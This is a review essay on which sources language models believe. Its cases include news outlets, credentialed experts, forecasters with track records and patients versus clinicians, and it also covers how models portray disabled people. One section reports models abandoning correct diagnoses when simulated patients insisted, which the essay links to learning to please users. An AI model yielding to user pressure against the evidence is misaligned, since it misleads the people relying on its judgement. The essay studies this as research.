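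*Whose Facts Win?* does not recommend its ranking as an ideal. Its ethics statement says that trust in institutions is generally good, but that institutions tend to reproduce society's inequalities. On those inequalities, marginalised individuals can be more credible than the institutional view that drowns them out.

Another approach is to remove copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news and showed each model only one report from each group of detected copies. The models accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies and at most 4.2 points fewer of the true claims. But the detector compared wording and missed every article that a language model had rewritten. A second detector, which compared names, figures and quotations, caught most of these rewrites but only 17% of the real articles that shared a source with another article. Neither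 method would catch a shared assumption, because writers can all underestimate the quality of life with a disability without copying one another.

### Judging a source and acting on the judgement

Telling a good newspaper from a bad one is harder than ranking broad types of source, such as governments above social media users. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them a particular news site had given a figure, and asked again. The 132 sites were real, with published reliability ratings, and the figures were either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three.

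How much models changed their answers was almost unrelated to the site's reliability (a correlation of about 0.03) or its popularity (0.07). Larger and newer models, including GPT-5, were no better at giving more weight to reliable sites, although they were better at judging whether the figure itself would bring them closer to the truth.

Asking the models to rate each site before answering raised the correlation with reliability to 0.089. Their ratings correlated moderately with the published ones (0.41), and the changes in their answers followed their own ratings more closely (0.46). The models therefore misjudged some sites and also did not fully use their own ratings.

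The researchers assigned figures without regard to the site, so reliable sites gave wrong figures as often as unreliable ones. A model that already knew an answer had good reason to reject a figure three times too high from any newspaper, which would lower the correlation with reliability. The 0.46 may be too high, because the models rated each site in the same step as they responded to its claim, and an absurd figure could have lowered both the rating and the change.

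Models make better use of a source's reliability when the prompt states it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. They also followed a false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief. A disabled user who contradicts an expert could be at the same disadvantage, although a test that uses false claims is only weak evidence about matters the user knows better than the expert.

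Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, examined the gap between what models say about sources and how they use them. They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, imitating sources that ranged from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. In one example, an encyclopedia article put a disability institute's budget at $11 billion, while a story about a mother waiting for her son's care plan put it at $9.5 billion. The prompts told models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the range of error rates across sources.

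| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only a poor source has the answer | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Follow the better of two contradictory sources | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Write a summary that leaves out the poorer source's claim | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

All the models could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked separately. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which write out intermediate steps before answering, acted more consistently with those judgements than the other models did. When two sources contradicted each other, o3 made errors in at most 8% of cases for eleven of the twelve pairings. Yet it almost always repeated claims from a poor source when no other source contradicted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes used material it had flagged as unreliable. For example, it noted that a piece of fan fiction was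 not factual but still included the story's invented grant programme in its summary.

Error rates for summaries were highest with Reddit-style documents. The three models included a claim from these documents in 57% to 87% of summaries, and the test counts each such summary as a failure. That is reasonable when the topic is an agency's budget, but a model with a perfect score might also leave out forum posts by disabled people about their own conditions.

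Newer models still have the gap. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and three from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family. Each model read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some conversations, one source supported its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error far too small for a sample of 2,400.

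When the models reviewed that claim alone, all six identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time, but in the conversation they gave it nearly as much weight as a valid one. Across all the subjects, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible margin in 15% of its written reasoning, and in 65% of those cases it endorsed the source anyway. A checklist of errors to look for did not help the models distinguish false statistics from valid ones. Where it reduced their trust in false statistics, it also reduced their trust in valid ones.

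A source that disagreed with the other three and described no method had almost no influence. Much personal testimony fits this description. Someone who writes "I have lived with this for 20 years and my life is good" gives no sample size or margin of error, and could have less influence than a clinician who presents a poor survey in technical language. The experiment covered business and disease statistics, so it is only plausible that the result extends to personal testimony.

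### From birth dates to lived experience

The experiment with tables shows that labels and repetition can each change an answer when nothing else favours either side. It does not test first-hand knowledge, because no table came from Sarah Kim herself, even when the source for her date of birth was a person or social media user. It makes sense to favour a civil registry over a stranger on a date of birth, since the registry keeps official records of birth dates, but no office keeps an equivalent record of whether people find their lives worth living. A better test would make Sarah Kim one of the sources and ask about her date of birth in some prompts and her satisfaction with her life in others.

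Inventing the facts also removes the expectations a model brings from training. In a real conversation about spinal cord injury, the model already has a default answer. Kawada and Kellis found that models were more easily persuaded of an answer to which they already gave a high probability, even when it was wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models made the best use of outside information on subjects where their own answers were already accurate. If a model's default about disability is too gloomy, a pessimistic forecast may have an advantage over a patient's account before the source labels have any effect.

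A forced choice also prevents a model from reporting both views and saying who holds them. To allow for this, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) included 1,010 sets of differing perspectives with no single right answer in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. They asked models for a summary and estimated how much each document contributed to it. On a scale from 0 (equal contributions) to 100 (complete reliance on one document), GPT-5 scored 29.8, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 31.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 33.9. Part of the imbalance arose because models drew more on documents near the beginning of the prompt, so placing the patient's account last could reduce its influence.

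A score of 0 would not necessarily be fair to insiders either. If four documents come from clinicians and one from a patient, and all five contribute equally, the patient's account makes up a fifth of the summary no matter how much the clinicians' views overlap.

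## Which speakers models believe, and on which subjects

Most models ranked governments and newspapers above individuals when tables disagreed about details such as a birth date. Such a fixed ranking would work poorly for questions about disability, where clinicians may know best about survival rates and patients about their own lives. Stahl points out that a treatment can succeed physiologically and still leave a patient unable to do the things that gave their life meaning.

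Several experiments show that models follow different speakers depending on the subject. In at least one, their choice of speaker depended on the vocabulary of the claim rather than on who was in a position to know.

### Deference to credentials

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they added one line saying which answer a person favoured, without giving reasons. The person had one of four ranks, which in medicine ranged from first-year student to board-certified physician. The table shows how these endorsements changed the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, the model answered 54.3% correctly.

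| Who endorsed an answer | Change if the endorsed answer was right (points) | Change if it was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The model also became more confident when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Most of the other models showed a similar gradient, but Qwen-2.5-14B became more accurate on algebra after a wrong endorsement, whatever the endorser's rank.

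Oddly, the model was less accurate when the students endorsed the correct answer than when there was no endorsement. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern on law questions, where its accuracy fell by 16.5 points when an undergraduate endorsed the right answer and rose by 19.7 points when the undergraduate endorsed a wrong one. It may have treated a novice's support as evidence against an answer, but its accuracy without any endorsement was only 27%, so the pattern could also be an artefact of near-random guessing. If the first explanation is right, attributing a claim to a low-ranking speaker could make a model less likely to accept it than naming no speaker.

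The four reasoning models among the 11 were about as easily swayed as the rest. However, Mammen and colleagues took the answers from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters instead of having them write out a solution, which may understate what reasoning models can do.

It is reasonable to follow a physician over a first-year student on a medical question, and the models had no way of knowing that in this experiment speakers of every rank were wrong as often as they were right. The harm comes from how much the models deferred, since a physician's opinion, given without reasons, was enough to overturn many answers they would otherwise have got right.

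Mammen and colleagues also looked for the source of this deference inside a model. They recorded its internal activity as it read correct answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student, with no job titles, and calculated the average difference between the two. Subtracting that difference from the model's activity made the model harder for a named expert to mislead. This suggests that expert titles and expert prose affect a model through some of the same internal features.

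Expert labels also sway models on questions where expertise is harder to define. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) presented four models with answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models. Across reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement tasks, the models conformed significantly more to the answers attributed to experts than to the others, even when those answers were wrong.

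Neither study tested whether an expert on one subject also influences models on other subjects. In the first study, physicians gave opinions only on medicine, and patients gave none.

### Matching the source to the subject

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, varied the subject. They gave 12 models pairs of items with equivalent content but different source names, and asked which was better. The models chose the paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were on health, but 19% of the time when they were on computer vision. They chose the retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

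The match was imperfect, since *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist conference for papers on computational linguistics. News outlets varied less by subject, perhaps because most cover a wide range of topics.

These preferences persisted with real articles. For 3,855 news events, the models chose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Swapping the outlets' names among the articles noticeably changed the models' choices. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened their preferences.

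Frequency does not explain the rankings in any simple way. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News had a high count and a low ranking, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high rankings. But the count includes criticism as well as praise, so an outlet may have a high count because people often accuse it of having no standards. The rankings could still depend on how the training text describes a source and how often it describes it that way.

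A source also has to be recognisable for its reputation to count. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the prompt named it, but in only 53% when the prompt gave its handle on the social network X. A model may have no information about the reputation of a personal blog or a forum user.

*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) examines a subject on which people dispute who the authorities are. Earlier researchers had asked people in 24 countries to rate the credibility of New Age statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. The statements were designed to sound profound but mean nothing. In a sample of 301 participants, the average rating was 4.34 out of 7 for the scientist and 3.69 for the spiritual leader.

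Guan gave the same statements to six models, which answered once as themselves and once in the role of each participant. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of the 12 combinations of model and role, and rated the speakers about the same in the other two. Guan then wrote new statements that were equally meaningless but used the vocabulary of physics. With these, the models rated the scientist higher in ten of the 12 combinations. Most of the change came from the spiritual leader's rating, which fell in every combination, by 0.4 to 4.6 points. The scientist's rating never rose by more than 0.9 points.

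There were only two statements of each kind, so the result shows that the reversal can happen but not how general it is. Because the statements were meaningless, neither speaker could have had better evidence for them, so the models must have been matching speakers to vocabulary.

Nobody has tested whether the same habit affects which speakers models believe about disability. If it does, a model might find a patient more credible on "what my days are like" and a doctor more credible on "health-related quality of life", although both phrases refer to much the same thing. A patient who uses the medical term might even lose credibility, as the spiritual leader did with the language of physics.

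### How far a good record carries

In another experiment, Guan tested whether a speaker who has been right about one subject gains credibility on others. The setting is an invented village where two people, Oren and Teo, forecast the river level each week. The prompt contains a log of 20 weeks in which one of them was right 18 times and the other 10 times. The model then rates explanations of other events in the village on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, a recurring fever might come from conditions in the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. The effect of the record is

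D = C(strong) − C(weak),

where C(strong) is the model's rating when the better forecaster endorses the explanation and C(weak) is its rating when the worse one does.

| Model | New river forecast | Natural cause | Spiritual cause | Spiritual cause, answering as a villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
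| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

Five models used the forecaster's record to judge claims about natural causes, but hardly at all to judge claims about spiritual ones. Llama used the record to judge new forecasts and almost nothing else, not even other claims about the same river.

The record might have had little effect on ratings of spiritual causes because the models treated it as irrelevant, or because they treated spirits as so implausible that no endorsement could help. Without an endorsement, they rated the spiritual explanations at 7 or below. Guan therefore had them answer as lifelong residents of a village where people take spirits to exist, which raised those ratings to between 26 and 63. The last column shows that the record still added little in most models. The exception was Qwen,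 where the record now helped spiritual explanations as much as natural ones, so implausibility probably accounts for its earlier result. The villager version used only one response per prompt, so its figures are less certain.

If models generally give weight to a speaker's track record only where it is relevant, insiders would benefit. A doctor's accuracy about survival rates would add weight to the doctor's forecast of complications, but not to the doctor's opinion of whether the patient's life is good. Likewise, a patient's authority on daily life would not extend to survival rates.

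But the experiment also gives reasons for doubt. In five of the models, the forecasters' record carried over to the cause of a fever, even though reading a river requires no knowledge of fevers. A doctor's record on prognosis could easily carry over to quality of life, since those subjects are more closely related. The models did separate natural from spiritual causes, but writers often use different vocabulary for those. Medical journals discuss quality of life in the same language as survival rates, so a model has less to tell the two apart.

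No one in the village spoke from personal experience either. The nearest comparison is a version in which the better forecaster explained the method behind the forecasts. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the forecaster's record added 19.2 points on natural causes when the forecaster read a marked post in the water, but the same record added only 10.5 when the forecaster relied on an intuitive sense of the river. With Qwen, it added 26.0 and 11.4. Personal testimony might lose influence in the same way, since it also offers no checkable method. But asking someone is usually the best way to find out whether they are satisfied with their own life, whereas intuition is a worse way to judge a river than a measuring post.

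### How rewards can turn a source into a shortcut

Fine-tuning can change which sources a model favours. Khan and colleagues compared two models built from the same pretrained version of Llama but trained differently afterwards, and found that their preferences differed markedly. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows one way this could happen.

They first studied 12 models as search agents, which look for products, hotels or academic papers on a user's behalf. Every model preferred some websites to others even when the items met the same requirements. The researchers then compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement, counting cases where the agent chose only one item. The agent chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and subjects) when it came from a preferred site and the better item came from a disfavoured one. When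 the sites were reversed, the agent chose the worse item 2% of the time.

To test whether training could create such a preference, Song and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one. They invented pairs of shops and trained three models to choose the product that better met a request. When one shop sold the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time if both products were equally good. When it sold the better product in 20% of the examples, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. With an even split, they showed no preference.

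The training rewarded only good products, but the shop's name was an easier clue than the product's details, so the models learned to use it as a shortcut. The same could happen with medical answers. Suppose human raters usually prefer answers that rely on clinicians, because most of their questions concern drugs and symptoms, on which clinicians are right. A model could learn to favour clinicians in general, even on quality of life, where that reason no longer holds. Song and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of shopping request, so it is unknown whether the shortcut would spread to a new subject.

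Training on balanced data can also weaken an existing preference. The three models initially chose Amazon over rival shops 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. After training in which Amazon sold the better product in half of the pairs, that rate fell to between 50% and 52%. To apply this to disability, a developer would need enough questions on which insiders give the better answer, and raters who recognise it as better.

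The agents also relied on the source when information was missing. If a page gave no price, some agents assumed a preferred shop would be cheap. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Similarly, a model that reads a short medical record that doesn't describe the patient's daily life might fill the gap with what it has learned about similar patients.

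Like *Source Preference in the Wild*, *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence that rewards can have this side effect. The researchers swapped the "high trust" and "low trust" labels on evidence while keeping the text the same. In their main test, this changed 10.5% of an 8-billion-parameter model's confident verdicts before it was trained with rewards for correct verdicts and 15.0% afterward, although trust was not part of any reward. Every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, so the label was a useful clue in this study too. In most of the additional changes, the model declined to give a verdict under one set of labels, which is a milder fault than switching from true to false. In a smaller model, training had little consistent effect.

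### The same facts in a patient's words

Patients and clinicians also describe the same illness differently. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tested whether this affects diagnosis and treatment. They had a language model retell the patient cases from 1,000 medical exam questions in three ways. The first was a clinician's summary. In the second, patients described their symptoms along with money troubles and pressure at work. In the third, they talked about family and tradition and used bodily metaphors. A check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts, and three physicians who reviewed 300 of them found no facts missing or altered.

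Twelve open-weight models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, then answered the questions. All of them did best with the clinician's version. Average accuracy was 63.5% for that version, 54.6% for the one about money and work, and 53.1% for the one about family and tradition. The models gave about 26% more wrong answers with the patients' versions than with the clinician's. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the gap was no smaller for them.

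One case shows how the errors can arise. A patient with a form of dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", where the clinical version has "no hallucinations". Eight of 11 models chose the correct diagnosis from the clinical version, but eight chose a different dementia, one known for hallucinations, when given the patient's version.

The patients' versions were more than twice as long, often added details such as a home remedy, and sometimes left the patient's age vague. None of these differences explained most of the gap. In 84 cases, the version about money and work happened to include the whole original text, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical version. The researchers do not claim that voice alone caused the errors, because they had generated the patients' versions at a higher temperature and only those versions were in the first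 person.

Asking a model to ignore the patient's manner of speaking reduced the gap by only 14%. The gap fell by about half when the same model first rewrote the account as a clinical summary and then answered from the summary, and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points. The model also added invented details to the summaries, 34% of which gave an age that the patient had not stated.

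The experiment measures how well models understand patients, not whether they believe them, because no clinician contradicted the patient and the correct answer was always medical. Rewriting would also be a bad remedy for questions about quality of life, because the model was instructed to leave out finances, family pressure, emotion and metaphor. These may be distractions in a diagnosis, but they are much of what a person would say about how their life is going.

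Clinicians' notes can also change how a model treats what a patient has reported, so a clinician can pass on a testimonial injustice to the model. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models invented notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. In the neutral version of one note, a patient still had pain of 10 out of 10, while in the other he was "insisting" that he did. A single sentence that doubted, blamed or insulted the patient was enough to make the models recommend less care, and doubt about symptoms had the largest effect.

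The effect on treatment was greatest for fibromyalgia, which no laboratory test can confirm. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had little besides the patient's word to rely on. If so, doubt about patients does the most harm when their own reports are the main evidence. However, some of the altered sentences may have changed the clinical content as well as the tone. "Poor effort" in a movement test is a different observation from movement "limited by discomfort", and a reader could reasonably treat them differently.

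### When patients diagnose themselves

Models sometimes defer to patients about a diagnosis. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), nine models diagnosed 1,391 cases from a patient's description. A simulated patient then insisted over three turns on a different diagnosis, without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis as their leading one 23.2% of the time on average, and 32.1% of the time when it was close to the right one. Newer commercial models did this less often. For the close diagnoses, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

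Patients who claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of dismissal by doctors were the most persuasive, winning 43.0% of the time. The models gave this history too much weight. Patients know it first-hand, and some people with rare diseases do wait years for a diagnosis, but it is weak evidence for any particular disease.

Pressure may explain more of this than trust. Patients who expressed doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named one. Six of the seven open-weight models adopted diseases that the researchers had made up. The patients were also the users in the conversation, and assistants may have learned to please users, which would not help a patient's memoir in a search result.

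Together with the results on patients' voices, this is nearly the opposite of a sensible division of authority. Models can misread a patient's symptoms, which the patient knows best, yet accept the patient's theory about the cause, which a clinician usually knows more about.

### Quality of life itself

No published experiment appears to have given models conflicting accounts of a person's quality of life, one from the patient or disabled person and one from a clinician, and measured which account the models followed. The closest studies each lack an essential part of this comparison.

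Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested how four models respond to what patients want. The prompts described a patient with cancer or heart symptoms and stated the patient's values, such as caring more about quality of life than about living longer. No one is a better authority on those values than the patient. The models acknowledged the values every time, but their recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the treatment should be.

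It is unclear whether that is too little, since Basu had no independent standard for how far a recommendation should move. Statements about quality of life and about risk had the largest effects. The study was a pilot with two cases and one run of each prompt, and the models rated their own recommendations. It is better evidence that a model's acknowledgment of a patient's values is a poor guide to its final advice than it is of the size of any effect. The prompts also included no clinician who disagreed with the patient.

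In *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain Experience* (2025), GPT-4 read what people with chronic pain had written about it and rated their pain and disability. Its ratings were close to those of human experts. On disability, the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with patients' scores on a standard questionnaire about the effects of fibromyalgia, and GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.42. A model can therefore read a patient's account about as well as a professional does, but both sets of ratings agreed only moderately with the patients' own answers.

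The most direct evidence on well-being involves no competing speakers. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared people's ratings of their own life satisfaction with four models' predictions based on facts such as income, employment and health. People in poor health were less satisfied with their lives, but the models consistently overestimated the difference. Poor health is not the same as disability, and the study does not show where the error came from, but the emergency staff who imagined life with a spinal cord injury erred in the same direction.

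## How models portray disabled people and relay their accounts

Many readers now get disabled people's views second-hand, from text a model writes in a disabled person's voice or from its summaries of online posts. Several audits compare such text with what disabled people wrote themselves.

### Speaking as a person with impaired vision

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested whether a model speaking as a member of a group sounds like the group or like outsiders. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, including people with impaired vision and people with ADD or ADHD. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The term "out-group imitation" covers these imagined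 answers and also what outsiders write about a group. The researchers told four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of each identity, and collected 100 answers to each question.

One question asked what it is like to have that identity in American society today. The researchers used six measures of similarity, some comparing words, some comparing meaning, and two comparing how difficult the answers made life seem on a five-point scale. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each group. For people with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24. On political questions, the models' answers were closer to the imitations in 27 of 48.

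In one answer on immigration, GPT-4 spoke as a person with impaired vision and said it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border. People with impaired vision have opinions about immigration like anyone else, and no obvious reason to begin with their eyesight when they give them.

The 24 comparisons reuse the same answers, so they are not independent. They also measure resemblance, which could come from too much gloom, cheer or talk about eyes. The category also included people who were blind, had low vision or were colour-blind, so sighted participants and models may have described blindness while some insiders were describing colour-blindness.

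### Why naming a group brings in outsiders

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to how identity appears in online text. People rarely state their own demographic group when they write, so a passage that names a group is often by outsiders writing about its members. A prompt that says "a person with impaired vision" therefore leads the model towards text that uses such phrases, much of it written by sighted people.

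An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose blind people write 1,000 posts and mention their blindness in 50 of them, while sighted people write 200 passages that mention someone's blindness. Blind people then wrote only 20% of the 250 passages that mention blindness. After a prompt that mentions blindness, a model that matches frequencies would give sighted people's text four times the weight of blind people's, even when asked to answer as a blind person. The other 950 posts, where blind people write about subjects like football or immigration, would hardly count.

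The results for other groups fit this explanation. The answers for a white person were closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons, more than for any disabled group, so the effect does not require low social standing. White Americans seldom mention their own race, so people of other races may write much of the text that names it. The effect was not consistent for people with ADD or ADHD, perhaps because many of them name their condition when they write online, but Wang and colleagues did not count who uses which label.

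The researchers tested this explanation by replacing "a Black man" in the prompt with a name common among Black men, such as Darnell Pierre. Names appear beside what people write more often than group labels do, and the answers for Black men and women usually moved closer to the insiders' own. This method would not work for disability, because a name does not reveal whether someone is blind. Vocabulary that blind people use among themselves might work instead, but the researchers did not test it.

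Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, compared generated text with stereotypes that Reddit users had reported about their own groups. They concluded that giving a model a persona was a poor way to control how concrete or specific its language was.

The models' answers also varied less than people's. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five points on the rating scale. Raising the temperature did not help much. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than the human ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which they say favours the most likely answer. That is doubtful, because a model that matches frequencies keeps the whole spread of answers when sampled at temperature 1, the default in their study. Later training, which they also mention for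 the GPT models, is a more likely cause. A reader who repeatedly asked such a model how people with ALS feel about feeding tubes would probably keep getting a typical patient's view.

### Posts that are too cheerful

In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) found that the disabled people models invent are largely happy, so the models are not simply repeating the pessimism of outsiders. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B to introduce themselves on social media as a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. Each model wrote 360 posts. For comparison, they collected 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums and checked that each poster wrote in the first person about their own disability.

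A sentiment analysis program classed 96.4% to 99.7% of the models' posts as positive, depending on the model, and 53.1% of the Reddit posts as negative. Another program detected signs of moderate or severe depression in 46.7% of the Reddit posts. It detected them in only one of Mixtral's posts and none of GPT-4o-mini's, even though a sixth of the prompts had asked for a person with depression.

The Reddit users also wrote more about pain, doctors, jobs and money, while the models wrote more about gratitude, pride, community and their "journey". Many generated posts told the same story, in which the narrator faces a challenge, grows through it and reaches acceptance. Few of the Reddit users' accounts ended this way. One autistic user described being constantly close to a meltdown and not wanting to talk to anyone.

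The forums are not a fair sample of disabled people's lives. People often post when something has gone wrong, and 204 of the posts came from a forum about depression. The models had to introduce themselves, which most people do politely. The study does not compare the forum posts with Reddit posts by non-disabled people, who might also sound unhappy. Its count of emotional words includes "surgery" and "hearing", which people can use without expressing emotion. These problems make the size of the gap in tone uncertain, but the gap is too large for them to explain all of it.

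The negative posts are also consistent with the disability paradox, because survey respondents rate their life as a whole, while a forum post is usually about one part of it. Someone who rates their life as good can still write an angry post on the day an insurer refuses to pay for a wheelchair.

The cheerful posts describe lives that nobody lived, so they are not insider testimony and contain no evidence about how such lives go. This is true even though they seem to agree with the insiders in those surveys, most of whom reported good lives. A generated post about "incredible experiences and opportunities" contains no details that an outsider could check, unlike Connie Panzarino's description of running a therapy practice while mostly paralysed.

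Outsiders also often tell stories about disabled people triumphing over adversity. Disability advocates and scholars use the term "inspiration porn" for stories that present disabled people as brave or determined in order to encourage everybody else. Cheerful posts can therefore be out-group imitation just as much as bleak ones. A developer who measured only whether a model speaks positively about disability would give these posts top scores.

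### Brighter than the forums, darker than other personas

Bombieri and colleagues also had the models write posts as "a person", with no disability mentioned. These were almost all positive too, so most of the cheerfulness has nothing to do with disability.

However, all three models used fewer words associated with joy and more associated with sadness when the narrator was disabled. Among the emotional words that distinguished the disabled narrators' posts, 39% of the associations were negative, compared with 21% for the non-disabled narrators. The non-disabled narrators also wrote more about careers, travel, food and festivals. The models had apparently learned to associate disability with struggle, and wrote about that struggle in a cheerful tone.

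Tone also drops when models answer questions about disabled people, much as it does in posts in disabled people's voices. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) gave 21 models 234 ordinary questions, such as how parents can support their children's education at home, and versions of each that mentioned one of nine kinds of disability. Depending on the model, 50% to 62% of the answers about disability scored at least 5% lower for tone than the answer to the matching ordinary question.

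These percentages look worse than they are. If tone varied at random from one answer to the next, nearly half the answers would still score lower. An answer about a child's impairment also has to mention difficulties that a general answer can leave out. Llama 3.1 8B's mistakes are firmer evidence, and people with the impairments in question would have noticed them at once. It recommended Braille and screen readers for people with hearing impairments, and accommodations such as wheelchairs for people who could not see.

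A model can also write proudly as a disabled person and still assume that the person is badly off. In *Mining Impersonification Bias in LLMs via Survey Filling* (2025), Bombieri and Rospocher had models answer a survey as 200 US residents. They found that mentioning a disability could shift the answers towards stereotypes, with disabled personas having less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction. Some difference in satisfaction would be realistic, but the models may have exaggerated it, as other models did for people in poor health.

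A better test would ask a model to value the same health states that patients and members of the public have valued, for example with the EQ-5D questionnaire. If the public gave a state 0.5 and the people living in it gave it 0.8, an answer of 0.55 would show more clearly than any measure of tone that the model had absorbed the public's view. The question would need careful wording, because a model might just recall an official value set. None of these audits compares a model's valuations with those of both groups, so they cannot show where the model's would fall between them.

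### Does training for inoffensive answers explain the cheerfulness?

Bombieri and colleagues suspect that the cheerfulness comes from fine-tuning. If raters penalised answers that seemed offensive or harmful, a model could learn to write proud posts for disabled characters instead of sad ones.

Some evidence supports Bombieri and colleagues' explanation. They cite earlier studies in which language models that predate chat assistants gave more negative scores to sentences that mentioned disability, and another in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more positively about disability than older models did. The non-disabled narrators were also cheerful, which fits the explanation because training to be pleasant would affect every character. But newer models also differ from older ones in size and training text. Social media introductions in the training text may also be cheerful already, whoever writes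 them. Bombieri and colleagues did not test any model before and after fine-tuning, so their explanation remains a reasonable guess.

Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, make the stronger claim that safety training distorts how models represent autistic people in particular. They gave ten models 2,120 sentences from Reddit discussions of autism and asked them to rewrite each sentence twice, once as an autistic person addressing autistic people and once as a non-autistic person addressing non-autistic people. Any distortion in both versions would be an effect of rewriting in general.

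Most of the shift in tone appeared in both versions. On a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the rewrites were about 0.30 more positive than the originals, and the autistic persona added only 0.01, which the researchers call negligible. The rewrites with the autistic persona also kept slightly fewer of the original words, a difference of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, but both versions kept the meaning about equally well.

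Even these small differences are hard to interpret, because several models did not do the task. Mistral NeMo often printed the heading "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic version and nothing after it. Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 described the rewrite they were about to produce instead of writing it, so the measures were partly comparing headings. The prompts also included an instruction to save the results in a spreadsheet, which may have caused some of these failures. Rizvi and colleagues attribute the failures to safety training because the failures varied more between model families than between model sizes, but they did not compare any model with an earlier version of itself.

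In the most informative part of the study, two autistic adults explained how they read 15 disputed sentences, and the researchers compared their reasons with the models'. One sentence asked whether "autism speak" had been good in the past. The autistic readers recognised the organisation Autism Speaks, while Mistral NeMo interpreted the phrase as the way autistic people talk. Another writer told a funny story about a mother who kept denying the writer's autism, and DeepSeek-R1 classed it as prejudice against autistic people. These models lacked knowledge that insiders take for granted, and making their tone more or less cheerful would not supply it.

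Out-group imitation does not seem to depend on safety training. One of the models that Wang and colleagues tested, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was fine-tuned on data with moralising answers removed. On most measures, its answers for people with impaired vision were still closer to outsiders' imitations. Because the model had still been fine-tuned, this result does not show what pretraining alone would produce.

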